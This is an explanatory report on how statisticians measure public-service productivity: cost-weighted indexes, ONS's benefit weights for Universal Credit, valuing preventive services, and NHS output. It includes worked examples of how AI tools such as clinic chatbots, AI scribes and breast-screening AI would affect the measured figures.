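In Kuosmanen and Zhou's plots of real data, the measured TFP of education and of health and social work declined substantially in both the UK and Finland between 1995 and 2020. They note that this conflicts with Diewert's result of zero TFP growth, and they argue that the series can be seriously misleading.

That may be true, but their paradoxes cannot be the cause. The data come from a database that calculates TFP growth with the formula above, with no estimate of f, and takes the volume of value added from each country's national accounts (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, *EUKLEMS & INTANProd*, 2023). Those accounts do not simply set output equal to inputs. Britain began introducing direct measures of government output in the late 1990s (ab Iorwerth, *How to Measure Government Productivity*), and EU rules now require Finland to count output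 in education and, where it can, in health.

Counted output can grow more slowly than inputs for several reasons. If schools hire more teachers for the same number of pupils, measured TFP falls. Whether it should fall depends on how much more the pupils learn, which neither country includes in its GDP figures.

The way the database measures labour can also lower TFP. Bontadini and colleagues sort workers into 18 types by age, sex and education, and weight each type's hours by its pay. If a hospital replaces unqualified staff with graduates, its labour input rises even if total hours stay the same. If the national accounts measure the hospital's output by patients treated, or by hours alone, output does not rise with it, so TFP falls.

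### Weighting activity by cost

Kuosmanen and Zhou argue that counting what the clinic does will not solve the problem as long as the weights come from costs. They assume that accountants can divide the whole cost of a service among its activities. The unit cost of an activity is then its share of the total cost divided by the number of times the clinic carried it out. To get output, statisticians multiply the unit cost by that same number, so the number cancels out and the activities add up to total cost, however much or little the clinic did. Kuosmanen and Zhou call this Proposition 1 and conclude that the first four paradoxes apply to cost-weighted activity too.

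The algebra is correct for a single year, but comparing two years is harder because statisticians have to choose which year's unit costs to use. Suppose the clinic provides telephone consultations and examinations, and its budget stays at £100,000 a month after it adopts the chatbot.

| | Before | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone consultations | 1,000 at £50 | 1,300 at £40 |
| Examinations | 500 at £100 | 600 at £80 |
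| Output at each year's own unit costs | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Output at the earlier year's unit costs | £100,000 | £125,000 |

If statisticians use each year's own unit costs, measured output does not change, as Proposition 1 predicts. The clinic does more, but each activity costs less, and the two effects cancel. If they use the earlier year's costs for both years, measured output rises by 25%. Inputs have not changed, so measured productivity also rises by 25%.

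The first calculation gives the value of output and the second its volume. Schreyer and Mas (2018) draw the same distinction for free health services in *Measuring Health Services in the National Accounts*. They cite Peter Hill, who proposed in 1975 that statisticians measure the volume of a service the same way whether or not it is sold on a market.

Diewert (2008), in *The Measurement of Nonmarket Sector Outputs and Inputs Using Cost Weights*, had already proved the point for a simple case with two medical procedures. For the clinic, £125,000 is what this year's consultations and examinations would have cost with last year's methods, and £100,000 is what they actually cost. The first figure goes into the output index and the second into the input index, so the difference between the indexes is the gain from better methods. If the clinic's methods had not improved, the two figures would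 be equal and productivity growth would be zero.

Statisticians get the same growth rate if they use the later year's unit costs as weights. When they apply the later costs of £40 and £80 to both years, output rises from £80,000 to £100,000, which is again 25%. The paradox in Proposition 1 arises only when the unit costs used as weights change between the two years being compared.

Britain's method avoids this. The Office for National Statistics updates the costs it uses as weights, but it compares years in pairs and applies the first year's weights to both. In the clinic's second year with the chatbot, the weights would be £40 and £80. If the clinic does the same work as the year before, output for that pair does not change, and the 25% gain from the previous pair stays in the index.

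Proposition 1 is a bigger problem in comparisons between hospitals or schools, where Kuosmanen and Zhou say cost-share weights are more common. Suppose two clinics treat the same number of similar patients equally well, one for £100,000 and the other for £80,000. If analysts use each clinic's own unit costs to weight its output, the more expensive clinic appears to produce 25% more, so the two look equally productive.

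Researchers can avoid this by using the same costs for every provider. *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026) measures hospitals' output with national average costs for each operation, so a hospital's higher costs don't raise its measured output. But the study appears to recalculate these averages each year, after removing inflation in hospital pay and prices. If AI made an operation cheaper in one hospital, the average would hardly change and the gain would show. If AI made it cheaper everywhere, the average would fall too, and the output figures would miss part of the gain.

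### When the chatbot answers patients by itself

So far the chatbot has helped the clinic's staff do more. Suppose instead that it handles 400 of the 1,000 telephone inquiries on its own, and that patients are served just as well. Staff hold the other 600 telephone consultations and still carry out 500 examinations. The chatbot is free, so its unit cost is zero and its 400 answers add nothing to a cost-weighted index. Measured output falls from £100,000 to £80,000.

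The effect on measured productivity depends on what the clinic does with its staff. If it cuts its costs by 20%, measured productivity stays the same, when it should rise by 25%. If it keeps all its staff and gives them longer with each patient, measured productivity falls by 20%. Better technology can therefore lower measured productivity under the method that was supposed to prevent this, but for a different reason from the one in the paper.

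Diewert analysed this problem in general terms. If a new procedure does exactly what an old one does, the correct output index simply adds the two together. For the telephone inquiries, that is (600 + 400) ÷ 1,000, or 1.0. The cost-weighted index is

600 ÷ 1,000 + (c₂ ÷ c₁) × (400 ÷ 1,000)

where c₂ is the unit cost of the new procedure and c₁ that of the old one. The cheaper the new procedure, the larger the error. For a free chatbot the second term is zero and the index is 0.6. Diewert compares this to a known bias in consumer price indexes, which can record no change when shoppers move to a new, cheaper shop.

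Statisticians could correct the error by giving a chatbot answer the same weight as a telephone consultation, as the ONS does for operations with and without an overnight stay. But they would have to be confident that the two are equivalent, and Diewert doubts that new medical procedures are often exactly equivalent to old ones. A chatbot may be as good as a nurse at telling a patient to see a doctor, but worse at noticing that the patient sounds confused.

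The UK Statistics Authority's review proposes another method, for preventive services such as diabetes programmes, that might work here. It would value each service at the cost of the later service it avoids, multiplied by the probability of avoiding it. Suppose 500 patients use the chatbot and 80% of them then don't need to call. Each chatbot session would be worth 0.8 × £50, or £40, and the 500 sessions would add £20,000, bringing output back to £100,000. Statisticians would need good evidence for the 80%, and the review proposes that they agree on the list of preventive services in advance, so that nobody can add a service later because it improves the figures.

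How much of this output belongs to the clinic is also debatable. Under the Atkinson Review's principle, a public service should get credit only for value it creates. A clinic can reasonably claim credit if it makes a chatbot its first point of contact, but not if patients consult their own chatbot at home and never contact the clinic.

### Weighting activity by what patients would pay

Kuosmanen and Zhou want statisticians to weight services by how much people value them instead of by what they cost. An examination costs the clinic twice as much as a telephone consultation, so cost weights count it as twice as much output, whether or not it does the patient twice as much good. They worry that this encourages public bodies to provide expensive services when simpler ones would help people more.

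Economists have two main ways to value something that has no price. In stated-preference studies, they ask people what they would pay or which of several options they would choose. In revealed-preference studies, they infer the value from behaviour. Chay and Greenstone (2005), for example, used house prices to study the value of clean air. Kuosmanen and Zhou point out that environmental economists routinely use both methods.

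Suppose a survey finds that patients value a telephone consultation at £60 and an examination at £300. If the chatbot helps staff do 30% more consultations and 20% more examinations, output rises by 23% using these values as weights, compared with 25% using cost weights. The choice of weights makes little difference here because any positive weights give a figure between 20% and 30%.

The weights matter much more when the chatbot deals with 400 inquiries by itself. If patients value its answers at £30 each, half as much as a conversation with a nurse, measured output falls by 6%, compared with 20% using cost weights. If they value the two equally, measured output does not fall. Willingness to pay therefore gives a free tool a weight above zero without assuming that it is a perfect substitute for a nurse.

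Statisticians have practical reasons for not adopting this method. Diewert agrees that the ideal weight is what a household would pay for one more unit of the service, but points out that experts find it hard to agree on such values for medical care. Statistical offices need objective, reproducible estimates, but a survey figure of £30 for a chatbot answer would depend on the question's wording and on how many respondents had used a chatbot.

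The UK Statistics Authority's review keeps cost weights as the default for similar reasons. It acknowledges that costs may be a biased guide to what citizens value, and that Atkinson chose them in 2005 because they were feasible. But costs are available for almost every service and are consistent with one another, so statisticians can add the output of hospitals to that of courts. The review also regards cost as a minimum estimate of value, because a provider would not spend more on a service than it thinks the service is worth. Patients might disagree with the provider's judgement, though.

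Under the review's rules, statisticians may replace cost weights only if strong evidence shows that the alternative is better for that service, and they must test it in experimental figures first. The alternative must also be in money terms, so that they can combine it with the cost weights they use elsewhere. The review found feasible alternatives for only two services, tax collection and the administration of welfare benefits. For tax, the Office for National Statistics now adjusts the cost weights by how much revenue each tax raises per pound of administrative cost.

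The review does allow people's preferences to count in quality adjustments, where statisticians must combine several results into one figure. It lists five possible sources of weights: prices, the time people spend on an activity, votes or surveys, laws and regulations, and estimates of wellbeing. For prisons and courts, ONS took its weights from the priorities of the inspection system because elected ministers had set them. The review recommends more research on whether such sources could one day replace cost weights.

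Weights based on people's valuations would still need to stay the same across the years being compared. The UK Statistics Authority treats a rise in the value of a year of healthy life as a rise in price, not as more health care. If statisticians used each year's valuations instead, the clinic's output would grow whenever its patients became richer and were willing to pay more, even if it saw the same number of them.

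## Universal Credit: when one case replaces six

A free chatbot that answers patients by itself can lower a clinic's measured output, because a cost-weighted index gives the chatbot's answers no weight. British statisticians had already faced a large version of this problem without AI. From 2013 the government merged six welfare benefits into one, called Universal Credit, and one claim began to replace several.

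### Six files become one

Universal Credit is a single payment for people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. It replaced Income Support, Housing Benefit, two tax credits, and the means-tested forms of Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the tax authority (HMRC) and local councils had run these benefits separately, so a family that needed help with both rent and children could have a file with each. The government moved people across gradually, starting with the simplest cases, and finished phasing out tax credits in April 2025.

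The ONS used to measure benefits administration by counting the case files that staff processed or kept open. According to the UK Statistics Authority's 2025 review, merging six benefits into Universal Credit could have appeared as a fall in productivity of up to 86% if all files cost the same and inputs did not change.

The review does not explain how it reached 86%, even in its chapter on social security. When one file replaces six, the count falls by five-sixths, or 83%. A fall of 86% would need one file to replace seven (1 − 1/7 = 85.7%), so the published number may be a slip, perhaps from counting Universal Credit among the files it replaced. Both figures are upper limits, because few households, if any, had all six files. Income Support, Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance were mostly alternatives for people in different circumstances. For a household with three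 files, the count would have fallen by 67%.

In 2018 ONS stopped using the measure and returned to the convention that output equals inputs. It planned to build a replacement quickly, but the pandemic diverted its staff. Until the 2025 fix, ONS therefore reported no change in the productivity of benefits administration after 2018, during the years when most claimants were moving to Universal Credit.

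### Weighting a claim by the money it pays

Suppose 1,000 households each receive £4,000 a year in Jobseeker's Allowance, £5,000 in Housing Benefit and £3,000 in Child Tax Credit. Each benefit has its own file, which costs £100 a year to run, so the 3,000 files cost £300,000. All the households then move to Universal Credit, which already operates elsewhere at a cost of £150 a file a year. They still get £12,000 each, and the cost of running their claims falls by half, to £150,000.

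| How statisticians measure output | Output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Number of files | −67% | −33% |
| Files weighted by administrative cost | −50% | 0 |
| Files weighted by benefit paid | 0 | +100% |

Under cost weights, a Universal Credit file counts as one and a half old files, although it replaced three. Measured output therefore falls by the same proportion as spending, as it would under the input method. The review explains that cost weights capture technical efficiency, the gain from running an existing process more cheaply, but tend to miss allocative efficiency, here the gain from changing to a different process.

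ONS fixed this in March 2025 by weighting each type of claim by its average payment. In the UK Statistics Authority's formula, last year's average payment for each benefit replaces the unit cost in the cost-weighted activity index. In the example, this year's claims come to 1,000 × £12,000 and last year's to 1,000 × (£4,000 + £5,000 + £3,000), both £12 million, so output does not change. Any saving in administration then shows up as higher productivity.

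ONS uses benefit weights only for Universal Credit and the benefits it replaced. It still weights other benefits by administrative cost and combines the two groups according to how much each costs to run.

Universal Credit claims also became more complicated as harder cases moved onto the benefit. ONS adjusts for this with a second index, which the UK Statistics Authority sets out in an annex. Suppose every claim includes a basic allowance of £4,000, and the share that also includes £5,000 for housing rises from 50% to 60%. At constant payment rates, the average claim rises from £6,500 to £7,000, so ONS would count it as 7.7% more output. ONS had no evidence on how much more work a complicated claim takes, so it assumes the work rises with the award.

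### Why the payments are weights and not output

In the national accounts, a benefit payment is a transfer from taxpayers to claimants, and the only output is the service of administering it. If transfers counted as output, according to the review, GDP could double because people handed all their earnings to somebody else. The office in the example would then appear to produce £12 million a year on a budget of £150,000, and a 10% rise in benefit rates would add £1.2 million of output without any extra work.

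Using payments as weights avoids this. The nominal value of the office's output still comes from its costs, and the payments determine only how ONS combines changes in different kinds of claim. Because ONS applies last year's payments to both years, a general rise in benefit rates does not affect the index.

The generosity of benefits can still affect measured output. If Universal Credit paid the 1,000 households £13,000 each instead of £12,000, moving them to it would raise measured output by 8%, although the office would serve the same households. A less generous scheme would lower it. The review acknowledges that the old and new systems are not always directly equivalent.

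### The same repair for tax collection

Tax collection has a similar problem, because some taxes cost much more to collect than others. ONS used to assume that productivity in tax collection never changed. It now counts the taxpayers or registered businesses for 11 taxes, which account for 89% of what HMRC spends on collection.

Suppose 1,000 people pay a tax that costs £50 a head to collect, and another 1,000 pay a tax that costs £10. Both raise £5,000 a head. If 100 people move from the expensive tax to the cheap one, output weighted by cost falls by 6.7%, from £60,000 to £56,000, although HMRC collects the same revenue. To prevent this, ONS multiplies each cost weight by the revenue the tax raises per pound of administrative cost. The expensive tax raises £100 per pound and the cheap one £500, so both end up with the same weight (50 × 100 = 10 × 500). Output then stays level while costs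 fall, so productivity rises by 7%.

HMRC measures its efficiency by the cost of collection, which is its spending relative to the revenue it collects. This was 0.50 pence per pound in the financial year ending 2022. As ONS points out, the figure improves when the government raises tax rates, even if HMRC does nothing differently. The Productivity Institute describes a study of British tax collection from 1850 to 2019 that also uses revenue as the output. The UK Statistics Authority rejects revenue as a direct measure of output, partly because it is a transfer and partly because more is not always better. A tax office that collects more than Parliament intended, for example, is overcharging people.

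### What the new figures show

When ONS introduced the benefit weights in March 2025, it revised the productivity growth of social security administration between 2010 and 2019 from −0.5% a year to +1.0%. Over the nine years, the revision turned a fall of about 4% into a rise of about 9%.

ONS's latest annual release, published in March 2026, covers 2023. Productivity in social security administration grew by 10.6% that year, because inputs fell by 7.4% and output rose by 2.4%. It was 18.1% higher than in 2019, while productivity across public services as a whole was 4.1% lower. ONS thinks inputs probably fell because DWP kept fewer of its temporary staff.

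The rise in output is harder to explain. ONS attributes most of it to Universal Credit, largely because people were moving onto it from the old benefits. But a like-for-like move should leave a benefit-weighted index unchanged. Perhaps Universal Credit paid these households more than their old benefits had, or some of the old payments were missing from the data.

Missing data had already distorted the earlier figures. *Managing demand and productivity* (Farias Arias, 2025), a set of slides by an ONS economist, put the rise in productivity between 2019 and 2022 at 16.2%. The March 2026 release implies about 7% for the same years. In between, ONS added tax credits and Child Benefit, which HMRC runs. Until then, a family moving from tax credits to Universal Credit added a claim to the count without removing one. ONS says including these benefits substantially reduces output growth, and it still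 labels the figures as in development.

These figures stop too early to show much effect from recent AI. In November 2026 ONS published quarterly estimates up to June, but it did not show social security administration separately and assumed no change in the quality of any service after 2023.

### AI that merges cases or prevents fraud

Suppose a claimant reports a new disability, and an AI system settles a disability benefit, an allowance for their carer and extra Universal Credit in one conversation. Output falls if statisticians count conversations, but if they count entitlements it does not, and the time saved appears as higher productivity. ONS counts claims for each benefit, so it would record this gain correctly as long as the benefits remained separate in law. If ministers merged them because the AI had made separate applications pointless, ONS would have to extend its benefit weights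 to the new scheme or repeat the problem of 2018.

Cost weights would also become harder to calculate. If one run of the software decides three claims, no accounting rule can determine how much of its cost belongs to each. ONS could divide the cost equally or in proportion to the staff time each claim used to take, and the choice would affect measured output whenever the three types of claim grew at different rates.

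Fraud prevention enters the figures through a quality adjustment. The Office for National Statistics adds up the percentages of benefit spending that DWP overpays and underpays, and subtracts the total from 100% to get a "correctness" rate. If AI checks cut fraud and error from 5% to 3%, correctness rises from 95% to 97%, and output rises by 2.1%.

For the 1,000 households on Universal Credit, this would cut wrong payments by £240,000 a year but add only about £3,200 of output, because the office's output is worth £150,000. The difference follows from the rule on transfers. Stopping a fraudulent payment leaves the money with taxpayers, which matters a great deal to the budget but does not mean the country has produced more.

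The adjustment could still understate what the AI achieves. Suppose fraud attempts are increasing and the error rate would have risen from 5% to 6% without the new checks. If the AI holds it at 5%, the correctness rate does not change and the published quality gain is zero. The rates also measure the stock of wrong payments, so checks that block new fraudulent claims would affect them only gradually. The review recommends that ONS switch to measuring new errors.

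Another difficulty is that DWP's targets reward the department for finding and correcting wrong payments, with a goal of £1.7 billion for the financial year ending 2025. An AI system that stopped the same payments at the application stage would leave fewer to find. The review warns that such targets can create perverse incentives.

### What is a prevented appeal worth?

The claims office from the start of the report decides 10,000 claims at £400 each. Suppose 1,000 claimants appeal, and each appeal costs the office £500, so its total spending is £4.5 million. An AI system then checks every decision before it goes out, at £5 a check. Appeals fall to 600, and total spending falls to £4.35 million.

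The review's formula for preventive services, which could also value the clinic chatbot's answers, is:

value of preventive service A = fall in the probability of needing service B × cost of service B

The chance of an appeal falls by 4 percentage points, so each check is worth 0.04 × £500, or £20. The 10,000 checks add £200,000 of output, which exactly offsets the output lost from the 400 missing appeals.

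| How statisticians value the AI check | Output | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | −4.4% | −1.1% |
| At its cost, £5 | −3.3% | 0 |
| At the appeal costs it avoids, £20 | 0 | +3.4% |

To use the formula, statisticians must decide in advance which service B the preventive service replaces, know what B costs, and have good evidence of how much the preventive service reduces the probability of B. The review expects this evidence to come from official evaluations, which the Cabinet Office now collects in a single registry. If B would have happened years later, statisticians must also discount its cost, because a future saving is worth less than one today. ONS usually revises fixed factors like the probability every five years. That may be adequate for a diabetes class, but an AI checker could get better or worse several times between revisions.

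The formula leaves out what the claimant gains by getting the right money without months of waiting. Martin Weale, an economist the review commissioned to study prevention, proposed a method that would include such gains in *New Medical Treatments, Quality Improvements and Public Health Measures* (2024). The method starts from a new service's reservation price, the price so high that nobody would buy it. In health care, Weale sets this at the value of the extra years of healthy life the service brings, plus the treatment costs it avoids. Introducing the service then counts as a fall in price from that level to its actual cost, and when spending is unchanged, a lower price means more output.

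Weale's *Public health measures and the National Accounts* applies the method to classes for people at risk of diabetes. Three years afterwards, 12.7% of participants had developed the disease, compared with 15.4% of similar people who did not take part. That is 2,700 fewer cases for every 100,000 people referred. If each avoided case saves one year of healthy life, valued at £30,000, the health gain is worth £81 million, and the avoided treatment costs are another £39 million. The review's formula would count only the £39 million, about a third of the total.

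The effect on the output of the whole health service is tiny under either approach. The classes cost about £17 million, just under 14% of the £120 million, when the health service was spending £151 billion a year. Weale estimates that they raised the volume of health services by 0.02%, roughly half from the extra spending on classes and half from the fall in price.

Weale's method needs everything the review's formula needs, plus an estimate of the health gain and a money value for it. A British health service can supply these because it already judges treatments by the healthy life they add. Benefits offices have no agreed measure of what a correct decision is worth. The method also requires an index that averages the spending shares of both years. An index that uses only the earlier year's shares gives a new service no weight, and one that uses only the later year's shares exaggerates its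 effect. ONS's indexes use one year or the other, so ONS would have to change them to adopt Weale's method.

Weale also points out that prevention can reduce the health service's output, and that this need not be a mistake. If fewer people fall ill, doctors have less to do and can move to other work. People may be better off even if GDP barely changes. Likewise, if nobody needs appeals, staff can do other work, and GDP will include what they produce. Crediting the office for avoided appeals is more useful for judging its productivity than for measuring the services people received.

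### Who chooses the weights

In the Universal Credit example, the same event lowers productivity by a third, leaves it unchanged or doubles it, depending on the weights. A statistical office that can choose weights for each service could therefore produce almost any result, even without being dishonest. ONS looked for a new method in 2018 because the old one suggested that productivity had collapsed. The review calls this counter-intuitive because the reform was meant to raise productivity, but a reform's purpose is not evidence of its effect. People are unlikely to search as hard for faults in a measure that shows an unexpected success.

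The correction itself is sound. Counting one file as a sixth of the former service was wrong, and using benefit weights does not require assuming that the merger saved money. If Universal Credit had cost £300 a file in the example, measured productivity would not have changed.

The 2025 changes tended to raise the figures. Besides social security, ONS revised up its estimates of annual productivity growth between 2010 and 2019 in education, from 1.9% to 2.1%, and in public order and safety, from −0.3% to +0.8%. But the growth rate for all public services rose only from 0.8% to 0.9% a year, and ONS has since cut its estimate for social security. Its new measure of tax collection shows productivity 7.8% lower in 2023 than in 2019. These results weaken any suspicion that the review, which the Chancellor commissioned, was meant to make public services look more productive.

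Valuing preventive services leaves more room for discretion. If a department says that its AI check prevents a £30 telephone complaint instead of a £500 appeal, the value of the check drops from £20 to £1.20. If it claims that the check cuts appeals by 8 percentage points instead of 4, the value doubles. Often, only the department that bought the AI will have the data. It could also count the same gain twice, since a corrected decision can both prevent an appeal and raise the correctness rate.

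The review would therefore have statisticians agree in advance which services count as preventive and which service each one prevents. It declined to adopt Weale's broader valuation for now, partly because it did not know how many services have evaluations good enough to support it. It agreed with Weale that a sound evaluation already separates what a programme achieved from what would have happened anyway, but it was concerned about incentives. If ONS gave diabetes classes full credit for better health and other programmes none, officials would have a reason to fund diabetes classes whether or not they did the most good. An AI tool with a favourable trial would have the same advantage over older services that nobody has evaluated.

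## The NHS: AI in a service whose activity is counted

Health care takes almost 40% of British spending on public services, more than any other service, so how statisticians account for AI in the National Health Service (NHS) affects the totals more than how they do so in a benefits office. The NHS keeps unusually detailed records, which let statisticians count operations, scans and consultations and adjust the count for patients' outcomes. Researchers have also tested some medical AI tools in randomised trials, which makes it possible to trace a measured effect into the statistics.

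### How a hospital stay becomes output

For hospital patients, ONS counts finished consultant episodes. An episode is the time a patient spends under one consultant (a senior doctor). ONS counts scans by the examination, laboratory work by the test, intensive care by the day in a bed, and the work of general practitioners (GPs) by the consultation. It weights each count by its unit cost, as in the index for the claims office, and then combines the results for the four UK nations, weighted by their health spending.

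These units can make an improvement in care look like a fall in output. Suppose a patient with chest pain is admitted under a general physician, who passes the case to a cardiologist. That counts as two episodes. If an AI triage tool sends the patient straight to the cardiologist, there is only one, and measured output falls. Researchers at the University of York avoid this in their own measure of NHS productivity by counting each hospital stay as one item. The UK Statistics Authority has asked ONS to assess the costs and benefits of doing the same. Intensive care is counted in bed-days, so an AI warning system that got patients out a day sooner would also reduce measured output.

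ONS measures roughly 12% of health output by its inputs. This is care from private and charitable providers, so the measured gain from AI can depend on who uses it. If a hospital uses AI to give more physiotherapy sessions with the same staff, its measured output rises, but if it sends the patients to a private AI physiotherapy clinic, measured productivity does not change, however many patients the clinic treats.

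ONS then adjusts the counted output for quality. For hospital treatment, it uses short-term survival after operations, the health gain from each procedure as estimated from research and patient questionnaires, and waiting times for planned care. For general practice, it uses records of how well doctors manage conditions such as diabetes, asthma and high blood pressure. It also uses patient surveys covering hospital wards, emergency departments, mental health services, GPs and dentists. The data all come from England, but ONS applies the result to the whole UK.

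These adjustments usually have a small effect. They added around 0.4 percentage points a year to NHS productivity growth before the pandemic and subtracted 0.2 points in the financial year ending 2023, according to NHS England's *NHS productivity growth estimate 2025/26 methodology*. *Productivity of the English National Health Service*, by Castelli, Nazerai and colleagues at York (2026), found that adjusting for quality raised the following year's output growth from 7.49% to 7.87%, mainly because survival and life expectancy improved. Longer waits to see a GP partly offset this gain. The York team left out the indicators from GP records that ONS uses, because the NHS had protected GPs' payments for those indicators that year.

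GDP excludes these adjustments, and ONS's productivity figures so far include them only up to 2023. If an AI tool adopted by a hospital in 2025 improved care without changing the number of patients or staff, the published figures could not yet show the improvement.

### Software that writes the notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check. Lukac and colleagues tested two scribes in a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to one scribe, the other, or their usual practice for two months. Compared with usual practice, one scribe cut the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5%. The other cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

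If doctors spend a quarter of their day on notes, a 9.5% cut in that time frees about 2.4% of the day, or 11 minutes in eight hours. The effect on the statistics depends on how doctors use those 11 minutes. If they see more patients, measured output could rise by up to 2.4%. If they spend longer with each patient, the number of consultations stays the same, and the gain might show up only as a better score in a patient survey. If they stop finishing their notes at home in the evening, measured output stays the same, and so does measured labour, because ONS counts full-time equivalent staff and not unpaid hours. The hospital still pays for the scribe software, which counts as an input, so measured productivity falls slightly.

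A study of an AI scribe at several London NHS sites found bigger effects. Great Ormond Street Hospital, which led the study of more than 7,000 patients, reported in 2025 that appointments were 8.2% shorter and emergency doctors saw 13.4% more patients per shift. The study was not randomised, so some of the difference may come from which doctors chose to take part or which shifts they worked.

Even if the 13.4% is right, measured output need not rise by 13.4%. An emergency department treats the people who turn up, so if doctors work faster, patients wait less, but the number of attendances stays much the same unless fewer people give up and leave. ONS adjusts for waiting times only in planned hospital treatment, and NHS England does not adjust for them at all. The gain would therefore show up mainly if the hospital needed fewer shifts, which would reduce inputs. In a clinic with a long waiting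 list, shorter appointments could quickly lead to more appointments, which both organisations would count.

### Reading breast scans

In the NHS, as in Sweden, two specialists normally read each breast-screening scan. Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, guided by marks from the AI.

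Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group, a cut of 44%. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, and 262 in the other, or 5.0 per 1,000. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported that cancers found between screening rounds, which are often ones that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

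Until 2025 ONS left breast screening out of health output because the data were too poor. It now includes breast screening in England, along with screening for bowel cancer, cervical cancer and a swelling of the main artery in the abdomen. ONS counts screenings rather than readings, so using one reader instead of two does not lower output. Suppose a screening costs £60, of which £10 pays for the readings. If AI cuts the number of readings by 44% and costs nothing, the cost of a screening falls to £55.60 and productivity rises by about 8%.

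That result assumes that the NHS spends less on radiologists, but a hospital short of them is more likely to move them to other scans. If the hospital then carries out more scans, output rises. If the radiologists instead work through a backlog of scans already taken, reports arrive sooner but the number of examinations stays the same.

The 76 additional cancers affect the figures indirectly, by leading to more biopsies and operations, which raise both output and inputs. ONS gives a screening the same weight whether or not it finds a cancer, and it has not yet applied the review's method for valuing preventive services to health care. Of the 76 cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, but an operation to remove one adds as much output as an equally costly operation that saves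 a life.

The quality adjustment would correct little of this. The survival measure covers the period shortly after an operation, which nearly all breast cancer patients survive, so the years of life that women gain from earlier treatment would barely affect it. If earlier treatment spared some of them chemotherapy, measured output would fall.

NHS England measures scans differently. Its imaging data cover MRI, CT and most ultrasound scans, and its list of counted activity does not mention breast screening. Inputs still include hospitals' spending on radiologists. A hospital could therefore appear less productive if it hired staff to screen more women, and would appear more productive if it used AI to free radiologists for CT scans.

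### Patients who do not stay overnight, or do not come at all

Some AI tools could help hospitals treat patients in cheaper settings, for instance by predicting who can safely go home on the day of an operation. Under ordinary cost weights, this shift counts as lost output, as it did when the claims office moved complicated claims to the simple route. NHS England illustrates the problem with two services that have the same result for patients, one costing £100 and the other £500. A hospital starts with 15 patients in each, then moves three from the £500 service to the £100 one.

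| | Before | After | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the £100 service | 15 | 18 | |
| Patients in the £500 service | 15 | 12 | |
| Output with separate weights | £9,000 | £7,800 | −13% |
| Output with an equal weight of £300 | £9,000 | £9,000 | 0 |

With separate weights, output and costs fall by the same proportion, so productivity does not change. With the equal weight, which is the average cost of the 30 treatments, costs fall by 13% but output does not change, so productivity rises by 15%.

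In spring 2025, ONS adopted equal weights for overnight and day-case operations in England and applied them to its figures from the financial year ending 2015. The equal weights apply to operations in the same Healthcare Resource Group, a category of clinically similar treatments that need similar resources. They apply to outpatient procedures only where the NHS pays the same price in both settings. Wales and Northern Ireland already combined overnight and day cases in the data they supplied. Scotland did not, so when the UK Statistics Authority's review came out, moving an operation from an overnight stay to a day case in a Glasgow hospital would still have lowered measured output.

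The rule also covers ambulance services in England, so telephone advice, treatment at the scene and a journey to hospital all have the same weight. If AI helps clinicians resolve more emergency calls by telephone, output does not change and the saving on ambulances appears as higher productivity. Castelli and colleagues likewise give a GP appointment the same weight whether it is in person, by telephone or by video.

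Care is harder to credit when it avoids a hospital visit. GPs in England can ask a hospital specialist for advice before referring a patient. If the advice makes the referral unnecessary, NHS England credits the hospital with the average cost of a first outpatient appointment. ONS's list of activities for its quarterly health output includes outpatient appointments but not this kind of advice.

Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 referrals a month, and each first appointment costs £200. An AI system then makes 200 of these appointments unnecessary. In one version, the AI drafts advice for each case and a specialist checks and sends it, which costs £40 in specialist time. In the other, the GP consults the AI directly and never contacts the hospital. In both versions the AI is free and the patients do equally well.

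| | Hospital's costs | True productivity | NHS England: output | NHS England: productivity | ONS quarterly list: output | ONS quarterly list: productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist advises the GP, using AI | −16% | +19% | 0 | +19% | −20% | −5% |
| GP uses the AI without the hospital | −20% | +25% | −20% | 0 | −20% | 0 |

NHS England's method gives the right answer as long as a specialist is involved. If AI makes the specialist unnecessary, there is no advice request to count, so the method records no gain from the most productive arrangement in the table. It may be right not to count a gain for the hospital in that case, but NHS England's measure would also miss any gain by the GP, because it covers only NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances, and community and mental health services.

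Emergency departments raise the same difficulty. An AI service might persuade someone with a minor complaint to see a GP instead, and a GP consultation has a much lower weight than an emergency attendance. The UK Statistics Authority's review devised a correction that would value unnecessary emergency attendances as if they were GP consultations. Early estimates suggested that the effect on output was very small, so ONS did not adopt it. That decision reflects how many patients moved between the two services in the past, and the review advised ONS to reconsider if the numbers grew.

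### How revisions moved the growth rate

In the space of nine months in 2026, ONS published three estimates of how fast healthcare productivity had grown in 2024.

| Published | Inputs, 2024 | Output, 2024 | Productivity, 2024 | Productivity, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.4% | not yet available |
| August 2026 | 4.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| November 2026 | 4.2% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 1.1% |

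In May, ONS published no separate figures for health care while it reworked the data on inputs. The August change came mostly from the deflator for NHS payments to GPs, dentists and opticians, most of whom run private businesses, according to ONS's *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026). ONS had been deriving the price of their services from movements in output, as is the practice in the national accounts. The resulting price index fell by 1.5% in 2024 and 1.2% in 2025, although prices in general were rising.

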